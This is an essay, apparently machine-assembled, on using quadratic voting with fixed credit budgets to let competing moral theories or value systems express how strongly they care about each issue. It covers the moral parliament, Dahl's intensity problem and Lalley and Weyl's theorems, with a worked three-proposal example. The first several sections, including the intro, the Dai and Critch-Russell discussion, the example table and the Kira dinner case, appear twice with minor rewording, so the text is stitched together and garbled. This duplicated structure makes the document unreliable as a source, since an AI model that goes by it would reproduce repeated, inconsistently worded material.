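# Quadratic voting and vote budgets as a way for value systems to express how much they care

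## Why several value systems sharing one decision need a way to show intensity

Quadratic voting is a rule under which voters buy votes, and casting v votes on an issue costs v squared. Voters pay either in money or in voice credits, which are points that each voter receives in a fixed budget and can use only in the vote. Economists and legal scholars developed the rule for citizens and shareholders, but the voters could in principle be value systems, meaning moral theories or sets of goals that rank outcomes and have a share in a joint decision. A budget of credits might let such systems show how much they have at stake on each issue. Nobody appears to have published a worked-out scheme of this kind, so any assessment has to draw on separate research about voting, moral uncertainty, and agents that serve several parties.

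### How value systems come to share a decision

The most familiar case is a single person who does not know which moral theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Philosophers model someone like Alice as giving each of several moral theories a credence, which is the probability she assigns to its being right. The theories disagree about how she should spend the £20, but she can spend it only once.

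Several parties can also end up sharing one agent. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that two AIs with different goals might prefer merging to trading. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function gives every outcome a number) and hand over everything they own. Trading partners must keep bargaining and enforcing their deals, whereas merging AIs need only check the new AI while they build it. The weights might depend on each AI's strength. In a scenario from the forum page *value handshakes*, one AI has a 60% chance of winning a war and the other 40%, so they agree on a successor that turns the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. One objection, raised in the forum post *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, is that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to merge. This seems to be a stronger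 objection to averaging than to sharing a decision, because a party that cannot write its values down as a formula could still send someone to vote on its behalf.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask how far an agent jointly obtained by several people, companies or states should prioritise each one's interests. Their main result concerns parties who disagree about facts as well as values. For example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. If a robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour right, each expects a value of 27, compared with 20 from an even split. However, no robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities will follow that policy. Disagreement over facts is a separate problem, so the example below assumes that the value systems agree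 on what each proposal would do.

Even an AI that serves one user faces this difficulty because, as Szabo and Modgil (2026) point out in *Accounting for Context*, individuals as well as societies hold several moral views at once. They add that the weight of a theory should depend on circumstances. For instance, consequentialist theories assume that an agent can predict the effects of its actions, and often it cannot.

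The moral parliament, which Bostrom sketched in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, is the best-known picture of how one mind might settle such disagreements. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imagined assembly in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the assembly decides. Bostrom suggests that someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede nearly everything else to get that. Newberry and Ord (2021) later formalized the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They write that when several decisions come up together, delegates can spend as much or as little of their "negotiating capital" on each as they see fit. Voice credits would turn this figurative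 capital into an actual quantity that delegates could spend.

### What one vote per issue loses

Suppose a decision-maker has equal credence in three value systems, Welfare, Liberty and Nature, each represented by one delegate. The delegates must decide on three proposals: a building programme, a repeal of rules on personal conduct, and a land reserve. A system's stake in a proposal is how much better or worse passing it would be than rejecting it, measured on that system's own scale. A failed proposal counts as 0 for every system. The numbers are invented.

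| Proposal | Welfare | Liberty | Nature | Majority result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building programme | +8 | −1 | −4 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Repeal of conduct rules | −4 | +8 | −1 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Land reserve | +1 | +4 | +8 | Passes, 3 to 0 |

Under majority rule only the reserve passes, which leaves Welfare with 1, Liberty with 4 and Nature with 8. The building programme fails even though it is by far the most important item to Welfare and the least important to Liberty, and Nature opposes it only half as strongly as it favours the reserve. The repeal fails in the same way, with Liberty strongly in favour, Welfare moderately against and Nature barely against. A yes-or-no ballot counts −1 and −4 as equal votes, so a +8 cannot outweigh them.

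In 1956, the political theorist Robert Dahl called this the "Problem of Intensity". *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) summarises his view that an intense minority should be able to beat an indifferent majority, but only if the minority really is intense and the majority really is indifferent. Dahl doubted that any practical rule could achieve this, partly because intensities are so hard to observe. *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) gives the example of two couples deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four don't much care, but Mr Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and badly wants to sit and chat, so most people would let him have his way.

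In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) describe a park that is worth $100 to each of 10,000 residents, while 11,000 others would each pay $2 to prevent it. The majority blocks the park, and the town forgoes a net gain of $978,000. They also note that some of the oldest assemblies did account for intensity in a rough way. The Spartans voted by shouting, and men shut in a nearby house judged which shout was louder.

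Counting heads causes the same problem within one person's moral reasoning. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie. She gives 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams and favours linguine with clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals and permits only the lentil curry, and 20% to a view that simply forbids pork. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, at 50%. But one dinner matters very little on the human-welfare view, whereas on the view that counts all animals, the linguine involves the slaughter of creatures that matter morally. The curry has only a 30% chance of being permissible, but no view gives a strong reason against it. Newberry and Ord think a moral parliament would probably choose the curry.

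A full ranking gives more information than a single vote, but it doesn't show how large the gaps between options are. MacAskill and colleagues consider a theory that scores three options at 10, 9 and 0. The Borda rule, which awards each option points for the number of others it beats, spaces the three equally, although the theory makes the second gap nine times as large as the first.

It doesn't follow that strong preferences ought to win because they are strong, and Kendall and Carey expressly reject that view. There is a serious case for ignoring intensity among citizens, because people are equals and so each gets one vote. This argument applies poorly to moral theories because, as the philosopher Andrew Sepielli has pointed out in a debate that MacAskill and colleagues review, a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. I think intensity matters in the moral case for a different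 reason.

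## Why several value systems sharing one decision need a way to show intensity

Under quadratic voting, a voter who casts v votes on an issue must spend v squared units of money or voice credits. Voice credits are points with no use outside the vote, and each voter receives a fixed budget of them. Economists and legal scholars developed the rule for citizens and shareholders, but the voters could in principle be value systems, meaning moral theories or sets of goals that rank outcomes and have a share in a joint decision. A budget of credits might let such systems register how much they have at stake on each issue. Nobody appears to have published a worked-out scheme of this kind, so judging whether it would work requires drawing on separate research about voting, moral uncertainty, and agents that serve several parties.

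### How value systems come to share a decision

The most familiar case is a single person who does not know which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Philosophers model someone like Alice as having a credence in each of several moral theories, meaning the probability she assigns to that theory's being right. The theories disagree about how she should spend the same £20.

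Several parties can also end up sharing one agent. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that two AIs with different goals might prefer merging to trading. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function gives every outcome a number) and hand over everything they own to it. Trading partners must keep bargaining and enforcing their agreements, whereas merging AIs need only check the new AI while they build it. The weights might reflect each side's strength. In a scenario from the forum page *value handshakes*, one AI has a 60% chance of winning a war and the other 40%, so they agree on a successor that turns the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The forum post *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* raises the objection that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to merge. This seems to be a stronger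 objection to averaging than to sharing a decision, because a party that cannot write its values down as a formula could still send someone to vote for them.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) asks how far an agent jointly obtained by several people, companies or states should prioritise each one's interests. Its main result concerns parties who disagree about facts as well as values. In the paper's example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Each would expect a value of 27 from a robot that gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour right, against 20 from an even split, but no robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities will follow that policy. Disagreement over facts is therefore a separate problem, and the example below assumes that the value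 systems agree on what each proposal would do.

Even an AI that serves one user faces this difficulty because, as Szabo and Modgil (2026) point out in *Accounting for Context*, individuals as well as societies hold several moral views at once. They add that aggregating these views should take account of circumstances. Consequentialist theories, for instance, presuppose that an agent can predict the effects of its actions, which it often cannot do.

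The best-known model of how one mind might settle such disagreements is the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) sketched in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*. Each moral theory sends delegates to an assembly in proportion to its credence, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the assembly decides. Bostrom suggests that someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks, because a weak theory can win what matters most to it by conceding the rest. Newberry and Ord (2021) set out the idea at length in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They write that when several decisions come up together, delegates can spend as much or as little of their "negotiating capital" on each as they see fit. They use the term figuratively, but voice credits would make this capital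 an actual quantity.

### What one vote per issue loses

Suppose a decision-maker has equal credence in three value systems, Welfare, Liberty and Nature, and each sends one delegate. The delegates must decide on three proposals: a building programme, a repeal of rules on personal conduct, and a land reserve. A system's stake in a proposal is how much better or worse passing it would be than rejecting it, on that system's own scale. A failed proposal counts as 0 for every system. The numbers are invented.

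| Proposal | Welfare | Liberty | Nature | Majority result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building programme | +8 | −1 | −4 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Repeal of conduct rules | −4 | +8 | −1 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Land reserve | +1 | +4 | +8 | Passes, 3 to 0 |

Under majority rule only the reserve passes, which leaves Welfare with 1, Liberty with 4 and Nature with 8. Yet the building programme is by far the most important item to Welfare and the least important to Liberty, and Nature cares half as much about stopping it as about the reserve. The repeal also fails, although Liberty is strongly in favour, Welfare only moderately against and Nature barely against. A yes-or-no ballot counts −1 and −4 as equal votes, so together they defeat a +8.

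The political theorist Robert Dahl called this the "Problem of Intensity" in 1956. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) summarises his view that an intense minority should be able to beat an indifferent majority, but only if the minority really is intense and the majority really is indifferent. Dahl doubted that any practical rule could achieve this, partly because intensities are so hard to observe. *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) gives the example of two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four people don't much care, but Mr Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists find it easy to say he should have his way.

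*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) gives the example of a park that is worth $100 each to 10,000 residents and that 11,000 others each count as a loss of $2. The majority blocks the park, and the town forgoes a net gain of $978,000. The paper also notes that some of the oldest assemblies roughly accounted for intensity. The Spartans voted by shouting, and men shut in a nearby house judged how loud the shouting was.

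Counting support without intensity causes the same problem within one person's moral reasoning. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie. She gives 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams and favours linguine with clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals and permits only the lentil curry, and 20% to a view that forbids pork but no other dish. If Kira picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, at 50%. But one dinner matters little on the human-welfare view, whereas on the view that counts clams, the linguine involves the slaughter of creatures that matter morally. The curry has only a 30% chance of being permissible, but no view objects to it strongly. Newberry and Ord think a moral parliament would most plausibly choose the curry.

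A full ranking recovers only part of the information that a single vote leaves out. MacAskill and colleagues consider a theory that scores three options at 10, 9 and 0. The Borda rule awards each option points according to how many others it beats, so it puts the same distance between the first and second options as between the second and third, although the theory's own scores make the second gap nine times as large as the first.

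The strength of a preference does not by itself show that it ought to win, and Kendall and Carey expressly reject the view that it does. There is a serious case for ignoring intensity among citizens, because people are equals and so each gets one vote. This argument applies poorly to moral theories because, as MacAskill and colleagues concede, one can be unfair to a person but hardly to a theory. Intensity matters in the moral case because it is part of what a person believes. Someone with credence in Welfare suspects that the building programme would be very good, twice as good as the repeal would be bad. A rule that uses only the sign of each stake ignores that difference in size.

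### Comparing stakes within a system and between systems

In the park example, dollars measure how much a resident cares about the park compared with other things money buys, and they also make it possible to add up different residents' valuations. Value systems have no common currency, so measuring how much each one cares about an issue compared with other issues does not make it possible to add up their valuations.

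Comparing issues within one system is easier. It needs what MacAskill and colleagues call an interval scale, on which the theory fixes the ratios between differences in value. If a function V represents such a theory, then so does kV + c, for any positive k and any c. A stake is the difference between the value of passing and the value of failing, so c cancels out and only the multiplier k remains. Welfare's stakes could be written as 80, −40 and 10 without changing the theory, because their sizes stay in the proportion 8 to 4 to 1 whatever the units. For a credit budget, intensity means the size of a system's stake in one issue relative to its stakes in the others.

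Some theories have no stakes in this sense, and so no column in the table, because they only rank options or leave some pairs of options unranked. The table also assumes that stakes add up, so that the reserve is worth the same to Nature whether or not the building programme goes ahead, but real proposals often interact.

Each system has its own free multiplier, so the numbers alone can't show whether Welfare's 8 is bigger than Nature's 4. Adding the table's numbers across each row at face value gives +3 for the building programme, +3 for the repeal and +13 for the reserve, so all three should pass. That would leave Welfare with 5, Liberty with 11 and Nature with 3. Welfare and Liberty do better than under majority rule and Nature does worse, so calling the result an improvement already requires comparing systems. Doubling Nature's numbers changes only its units, but the building programme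 then drops to −1 and fails, while the repeal still passes at +2.

A case on which two theories agree may not give them a common measure of value. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse-off. On both theories, saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug gives each person nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If the people have lived 16 years, saving one more of them is worth 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale. If they have lived 64 years, it is still worth 9 on the utilitarian scale, but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian scale. The exchange rate between the theories is 9 to 1 in the first case and more than 16 to 1 in the second, with no evident reason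 to prefer either.

The choice of exchange rate between theories can determine which one prevails. Bostrom imagines an action that adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2, and asks what someone who divides their credence between total and average utilitarianism should do. MacAskill and colleagues observe that total utilitarianism will win almost every practical decision about population if the two theories are treated as agreeing about worlds with a single inhabitant, while average utilitarianism will win if they are treated as agreeing about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants.

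Philosophers still dispute whether different value systems can ever be compared on a common scale. Where a true common scale exists, MacAskill and colleagues recommend using it to choose the option with the highest expected value across theories. The case for a voting scheme is strongest where no such scale exists.

### What a credit budget settles

A fixed budget makes each value system weigh its issues against one another. Credits that Welfare's delegate spends on the building programme are no longer available for fighting the repeal, so the delegate has to decide how much each matters. Asking for scores alone doesn't require that choice. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) contrasts its scheme, in which every voter gets the same number of credits, with score voting, in which a voter can rate each candidate from 0 to 5 or 10 without using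 up a budget.

Casella and Sanchez gave Californians a budget of 100 points to divide among four ballot propositions according to importance. Because everyone had the same total, differences in personal scale did not affect their measure of welfare. But, as they acknowledge, the points showed only how much a voter cared about each proposition relative to the others. A voter who cared deeply about all four would have handed out the same 100 points as one who cared only slightly about them.

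The same holds for value systems. If all of Nature's stakes double, their proportions don't change, so a delegate who spends by those proportions will spend the credits exactly as before. The budget therefore does not measure how Nature's stakes compare with Welfare's. It fixes each system's total influence over this set of issues by stipulation, and the system's own scale determines only how that influence is divided among them.

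One argument for the stipulation is that a theory's power then comes from its credence alone, so no theory can gain influence by treating every situation as momentous. Newberry and Ord count this as a merit of the moral parliament. Without this limit, a view on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human being could dominate someone's decisions even if they gave it almost no credence. The drawback is that when the agenda holds nothing important to Liberty, Liberty's delegate still has a full budget and spends it on minor issues, perhaps against proposals that are vital to the other two.

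When value systems have no common scale, any method that combines them has to stipulate how to compare the strength of their preferences. There are three main candidates. Priced budgets give each system credits, which its delegate uses to buy votes. Direct normalisation rescales each system's value function to a standard spread and adds the results without a vote, which requires someone to know those functions in full. Bargaining lets delegates trade support across issues, so what a system obtains depends on what it can offer the others.

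## The case for priced vote budgets

### The rule and the sincere ballot

Under a priced budget, each value system's delegate starts with B voice credits and a ballot that lists every proposal on the agenda. The delegate casts some number of votes, v, on each proposal. Votes in favour are positive, votes against are negative, and v can be a fraction. Casting v votes costs v² credits, and the total cost of the ballot must not exceed B. A proposal passes if the sum of all delegates' votes on it exceeds zero.

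The first vote on a proposal therefore costs 1 credit, the second costs 3 more and the third 5 more. A delegate with 81 credits could cast nine votes on a single proposal, or three votes on each of nine proposals, for 27 votes in all. Delegates can concentrate their votes, but they give up a lot of influence elsewhere when they do.

How a delegate should divide the credits depends on where votes are likely to matter. The pivotal chance, p, is the probability that one more vote changes the outcome of an issue. Suppose that p is the same for every proposal. If a system has a stake of s in a proposal, then v votes on it are worth about p × s × v to that system in expectation. At the best ballot, the last credit spent on each proposal must bring the same expected gain, because otherwise the delegate could do better by moving credits from one proposal to another. One more vote brings a gain of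 p × s and costs about 2v credits (the derivative of v²). So the ratio of s to v must be the same for every proposal, which means that votes are proportional to stakes. Spending the whole budget then fixes their size:

votes on a proposal = √B × (stake in that proposal) ÷ √(sum of the squares of all the system's stakes)

This is the sincere ballot. The pivotal chance and the units of the system's scale both cancel out of the formula, so a delegate doesn't need to know how large the pivotal chance is, only that it is equal across proposals. With few delegates it often isn't equal, which creates opportunities for tactical voting.

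Welfare's stakes in the three proposals of the running example are +8, −4 and +1. Their squares add up to 81, so with 81 credits Welfare's delegate casts 8, −4 and 1 votes. One more vote would take about 16 credits on the building programme, 8 on the repeal and 2 on the reserve, and would bring gains of 8p, 4p and p. The gain per credit is about p/2 in each case, so the delegate has no reason to change these votes.

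### Why the price is a square

Any rising price makes strong votes expensive, but among prices that are a power of the number of votes, only the square makes votes proportional to the stake. Suppose v votes cost v^q credits, for some q greater than 1. One more vote then costs about q × v^(q−1) credits, and by the same reasoning as before, votes are proportional to the stake raised to the power 1/(q−1). This power equals 1 only when q is 2.

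| Cost of v votes | Votes grow as the stake to the power | Votes for a stake twice as large | Building programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 2 | 4 times as many | Passes |
| v^2 | 1 | 2 times as many | Passes |
| v^3 | 1/2 | 1.4 times as many | Fails |
| v^5 | 1/4 | 1.2 times as many | Fails |

The last column applies each price to the building programme, where the stakes are +8 for Welfare, −4 for Nature and −1 for Liberty. At a cubic price the three delegates' votes are in the ratio 2.8 to 2 to 1, so the two opponents together narrowly outvote Welfare, as they do under majority rule. Welfare wins if the power is below about 2.8.

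Lalley and Weyl (2018) turn this argument into a theorem in *Quadratic Voting*. They call a pricing rule robustly optimal if the vote total always has the same sign as the total value to the voters, whatever the number of voters, their values and the chance that a vote is pivotal. They prove that, if all voters agree on that chance, only quadratic rules qualify. Under a quadratic rule, these voters buy votes in the same proportion to value, so the vote total is the total value multiplied by a positive constant. With any other pricing, some combination of values produces the wrong decision.

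Under a flat price, each vote costs one credit however many the delegate has already cast on an issue, so the best ballot puts every credit on the issue with the largest stake. This does no harm in the running example, because each proposal is some system's favourite and all three pass, as they do under a quadratic price. But suppose Liberty's stake in the building programme were −5 instead of −1. Liberty and Nature would then have 9 units at stake against the programme, and Welfare 8 in favour. The programme would fail by about 0.4 of a vote under the quadratic price, but pass by 81 votes to none under the flat price, because Liberty would have spent all its credits on the repeal and Nature all of its on the reserve.

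Cumulative voting, which gives each voter several votes in an election and lets them put as many as they like on one candidate, has this weakness. Storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, apply the idea to a series of yes-or-no decisions. In the version that she and her colleagues have studied most, each voter has one ordinary vote on every decision, which they cannot save, and a few bonus votes to use on any of them. If each delegate had two bonus votes, Welfare's delegate would cast three votes for the building programme against one each from Liberty and Nature, and it would pass. If each had only one bonus vote, the vote would tie at two all and the programme would fail.

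Lalley and Weyl say that flat-priced schemes of this kind lead to dictatorship by the most intense voters. That seems too strong for storable votes, because every voter still has an ordinary vote on every decision, and a small stock of bonus votes limits an intense voter's influence. But storable votes record intensity more coarsely, because the issue a voter cares about most gets the bonus votes whether it matters slightly more than the next one or ten times more.

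### The three proposals under quadratic voting

The three value systems each have stakes of size 8, 4 and 1, though the order and signs may differ. With 81 credits (8² + 4² + 1²), each system's sincere ballot equals its stakes.

| Proposal | Welfare's votes | Liberty's votes | Nature's votes | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building programme | +8 | −1 | −4 | +3 | Passes |
| Repeal of conduct rules | −4 | +8 | −1 | +3 | Passes |
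| Land reserve | +1 | +4 | +8 | +13 | Passes |

The totals match those from adding the stakes at face value, so the payoffs match too. Welfare gets 5, Liberty 11 and Nature 3, compared with 1, 4 and 8 under majority rule. The sum of the payoffs rises from 13 to 19, but Nature's falls by 5.

That sum means something only if the three scales are comparable, and equal budgets make them so by stipulation. Sincere voting amounts to rescaling every system's stakes until their squares have the same sum, and then adding them up. (Variance normalisation does something very similar, without a vote.)

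Not all three systems would have accepted the change from majority rule. Lalley and Weyl object that one vote per issue blocks trades of influence that could benefit everyone. Here, though, Nature wants only the reserve and already gets its best possible result under majority rule, so any change would be at its expense. Whether Nature has a fair complaint depends on whether the equal budgets were fair to begin with.

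The absolute size of the budget doesn't affect the result as long as delegates can cast fractional votes. With 324 credits each, every delegate would cast twice as many votes, and every total would double. If votes must be whole numbers, a small budget limits how precisely voters can express how much they care. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a voter with a single credit can only cast one vote on one issue.

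### From public goods to yes-or-no votes

The quadratic price comes from a longer search for ways to make people reveal what a public decision is worth to them. Tideman and Plassmann's *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (2016) traces that search to William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions. Its guiding principle is that people should bear the costs their choices impose on others. Edward Clarke applied this principle to public goods in 1971. Under his rule, citizens state how much money their preferred policy is worth to them, and the side with the larger total wins. Anyone whose statement changed the result pays an amount equal to the net loss that change caused everyone else. Each citizen then does best by answering honestly, whatever the others do. However, two citizens who want the same policy can both name an enormous sum and get their way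 without paying, because neither changes the result alone.

Payments become quadratic when voters pay the expected loss to others instead of the actual loss. Suppose a voter's statement shifts the total by x. The shift changes the result only if the others favor the opposite side by less than x, and in a large electorate the chance of that is roughly proportional to x. When the result changes, the others lose x/2 on average. Multiplying the chance by the average loss gives an expected loss proportional to x². Tideman and Plassmann describe this as a triangle of lost surplus.

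Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed a quadratic charge for public goods in 1977. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1980) replaced money with points, and their scheme is the closest precedent for a credit budget for value systems. In Tideman and Plassmann's account, the government first proposes a quantity of each of several public goods, such as miles of road and acres of park. Each citizen then spends a fixed number of points asking for more or less of each good, and the change they obtain in each is the square root of the points they spend on it. The government adds up the requested changes, announces new quantities and repeats the process until the requests cancel out. A citizen's best ballot is again the sincere one, which requests changes in proportion to how much they value a little more of each good.

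Tideman and Plassmann note that the result is efficient only when costs and benefits are measured in points. It would also be efficient in money only if a point were worth the same number of dollars to every citizen, which a government cannot arrange. They still call the equal-points outcome attractive where all the goods are public and the resources to make them already exist, because differences in wealth then have no influence. Value systems that share one decision-maker fit this condition better than citizens do. A moral theory has no private wealth, so there is no need to decide whether its delegate may exchange points for private goods.

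Glen Weyl adapted the idea in 2012 to a single yes-or-no decision, with votes bought for money. One round of voting is enough, since there is no quantity to adjust. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently devised a similar scheme, but theirs requires the organiser to know how widely voters' values vary. Weyl then worked with the statistician Steven Lalley on the mathematics and with the legal scholar Eric Posner on applications to companies and elections. In the version that Posner and Weyl recommend for politics, each voter pays the square of the number of votes they cast, and the organisers return the proceeds to the electorate equally.

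### What Lalley and Weyl proved

The argument for quadratic pricing assumes that a vote is equally likely to change the outcome no matter who casts it. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) analyzed how rational voters would behave without that assumption.

Lalley and Weyl's theorem covers one decision between two alternatives. Each of N voters puts a money value on winning and pays v² dollars for v votes. The values are drawn independently from a single bounded distribution that everyone knows, but voters know only their own values. Lalley and Weyl also assume that the payoff changes smoothly when the vote total is close to zero, as it might if a near-tie led to a recount or a coalition. They study equilibria in which voters with the same value buy the same number of votes and nobody could gain by buying a different number. They measure inefficiency from 0, where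 the side with the larger total value always wins, to 1, where it always loses. In every such equilibrium, inefficiency approaches 0 as N grows.

The proof is long because voters differ in their chances of being pivotal. When voters' values average zero, these differences are small, and votes are very nearly proportional to values. The number of votes a typical voter buys falls slowly as the electorate grows, dropping by about half when there are sixteen times as many voters.

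When one side is stronger on average, a single determined opponent can sometimes overturn the result. If the stronger side's supporters bought very few votes, an opponent could do this cheaply. If they bought so many that no opponent could afford to, they would face no threat and would stop buying. In equilibrium, they buy just enough votes that trying this is barely worthwhile for an opponent with nearly the most extreme value possible. Lalley and Weyl call such voters extremists. The probability that one appears is on the order of 1/N in an electorate of N voters, so the expected loss approaches zero as the electorate grows.

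### Why the theorem does not cover a few delegates with credits

Three delegates voting with credits fail the theorem's conditions in several ways, most importantly by using credits instead of money. A citizen who cares little about a decision can spend the money on something else, so the amount they pay is evidence of how much they care. A delegate has no use for credits except voting, and will spend them all however much they care. If the agenda has only one proposal, every delegate puts the whole budget into it, and 81 credits buy nine votes whether the delegate's value system rates the proposal as catastrophic or slightly bad. Quadratic voting with equal budgets then gives the same result as majority rule. Votes can show how much a delegate cares only when there is a second issue the credits could be spent on.

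This qualifies a claim in The Big Questions' primer *Quadratic Voting* (2018). The primer describes a version that gives each voter perhaps 100 credits a year, and adds that "what matters is not the currency, but the pricing scheme". That is right about how voters divide their influence among issues, because a quadratic price makes votes proportional to stakes in either currency. But money also indicates how much one voter has at stake compared with another, and credits don't. So even if value systems had a true common scale, a vote with equal budgets might not choose what is best on that scale.

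Lalley and Weyl's 2018 paper uses credits and avoids the problem by making two assumptions. The first is that voters face so many decisions, each of so little consequence, that the value they put on saving credits for later stays steady. This might hold for an agent whose delegates vote on thousands of small choices over many years, but not for three proposals settled at one sitting or the last few votes on any agenda, when saved credits are about to become worthless. The second is that society has distributed the credits fairly, meaning that the best outcome is by definition the one with the greatest total value in credits. For value systems, this assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is how their stakes compare.

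The theorem also guarantees nothing when there are only three voters, because it describes what happens as the number of voters grows without limit. Lalley and Weyl cite calculations by Chandar and Weyl for smaller electorates, in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few per cent of the attainable value, while one vote per person could lose nearly all of it. These results are encouraging, but they do not establish that quadratic voting would perform as well for delegates whose credits have no outside value.

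The theorem also requires private and independent values, and value systems are unlikely to have them. Someone weighing moral theories in their own head knows what each theory implies about a proposal, so the delegates' stakes can hardly be private. Nor are the stakes independent, because related theories tend to agree. Two versions of utilitarianism, for instance, will support many of the same proposals. Open information could improve a decision or make manipulation easier, but the theorem doesn't apply in either case.

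As of 2017, nobody had established whether any version of the theorem held for a series of yes-or-no decisions in which people buy votes with credits. In *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) study groups choosing among several alternatives, where members have limited budgets of money rather than credits. An earlier version of that work found that each person's spending shrinks as the group grows. Georgescu and colleagues infer from this that the results carry over to fixed budgets of credits, since in a large enough society even a small budget would cover what people want to spend.

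This inference looks doubtful. People spend little in the money version because they would rather keep their money. In Georgescu and colleagues' credit model, spending credits does not itself reduce a voter's payoff, so voters have no such reason to hold back and the budget limit may still matter. The argument also concerns large societies, and a moral parliament may have only a few theories.

### Proposals that use credits

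The credit version has mostly attracted interest because it keeps wealth out of politics. In *Quadratic Election Law*, Posner and Stephanopoulos (2016) find quadratic voting attractive in theory but awkward to fit into American legal and political traditions, so they propose modified versions that could survive legal challenge. In the main one, all voters periodically receive the same number of credits and divide them among the elections and referendums they care about. They argue that even a modified version would cure many of the existing system's faults. Their case rests largely on what American law already values in elections, such as competition and the representation of minorities, so it doesn't fill the gap left by the efficiency theorem.

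Georgescu and colleagues formally model voting with a fixed budget. Each voter casts a whole number of votes, positive or negative, on each of several options, and the squares of those numbers can add up to at most the budget, B. The option with the highest total wins, and a random draw breaks ties.

Their title refers to "multiple-issue" voting, but the issues in the model are rival outcomes of a single election, and only one can win. A moral parliament voting on three separate proposals can pass all, some or none of them. Under this model, with the ballots from the running example, the reserve would win with 13 votes and the other two proposals would fail with 3 each, although both have more support than opposition. The model could represent the full decision by treating every combination of passed and failed proposals as a separate option, which would mean 8 options for three proposals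 and 1,024 for ten.

Georgescu and colleagues prove several results that hold with or without a budget. An option that at least half the voters rank first can still lose, which must be possible if the system is to protect against an indifferent majority. Adding an irrelevant option does not change which of two existing options comes out ahead, as long as voters leave their other votes unchanged. That condition is hard to meet with a fixed budget, because a voter who has used all of it can add votes for the new option only by withdrawing votes from the old ones. Voters may sometimes do better by rating another option above their true favourite. A computer can efficiently check whether a given set of ballots is an equilibrium, which would be useful to anyone building such a parliament into software.

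### The advocates' best case

Lalley and Weyl criticize ordinary voting for rationing influence. Each voter gets one vote on each decision and can't trade it, even when two voters would both be glad to swap. Quadratic voting lets voters buy influence, at a price that keeps those with the most intense preferences from buying all of it. Lalley and Weyl call it "an optimal intermediate point between the extremes of dictatorship and majority rule", but they describe high-stakes political uses as speculative, and inadvisable before smaller experiments have been run.

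Posner and Weyl argue that the usual protections for minorities, such as supermajority rules, second chambers and judicial review, give them either too little power to protect themselves or so much that they cause gridlock. They attribute this to the fact that none of these protections adjusts a minority's power to how much it has at stake. A quadratic price makes this adjustment. A minority can win on what matters most to it, but each further vote costs more, so it can't afford to obstruct everything.

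In one of their examples, majority voting leaves every group worse off. A majority approves a government project that brings groups A and B 100 each and costs group C 300. A similar project then passes at B's expense, and another at A's. Each group has gained 100 twice and lost 300 once, for a net loss of 100.

Credits prevent this result if the three groups vote on all the projects together. With 11 credits each, a group's sincere ballot is one vote for each of the two projects that benefit it and three against the one that harms it, since 1 + 1 + 9 = 11. Every project then fails, with two votes in favour and three against. The same would hold if the voters were three moral theories that one person was weighing. The outcome would be better than under majority rule by each theory's own standards, so calling it an improvement wouldn't require comparing the theories' scales.

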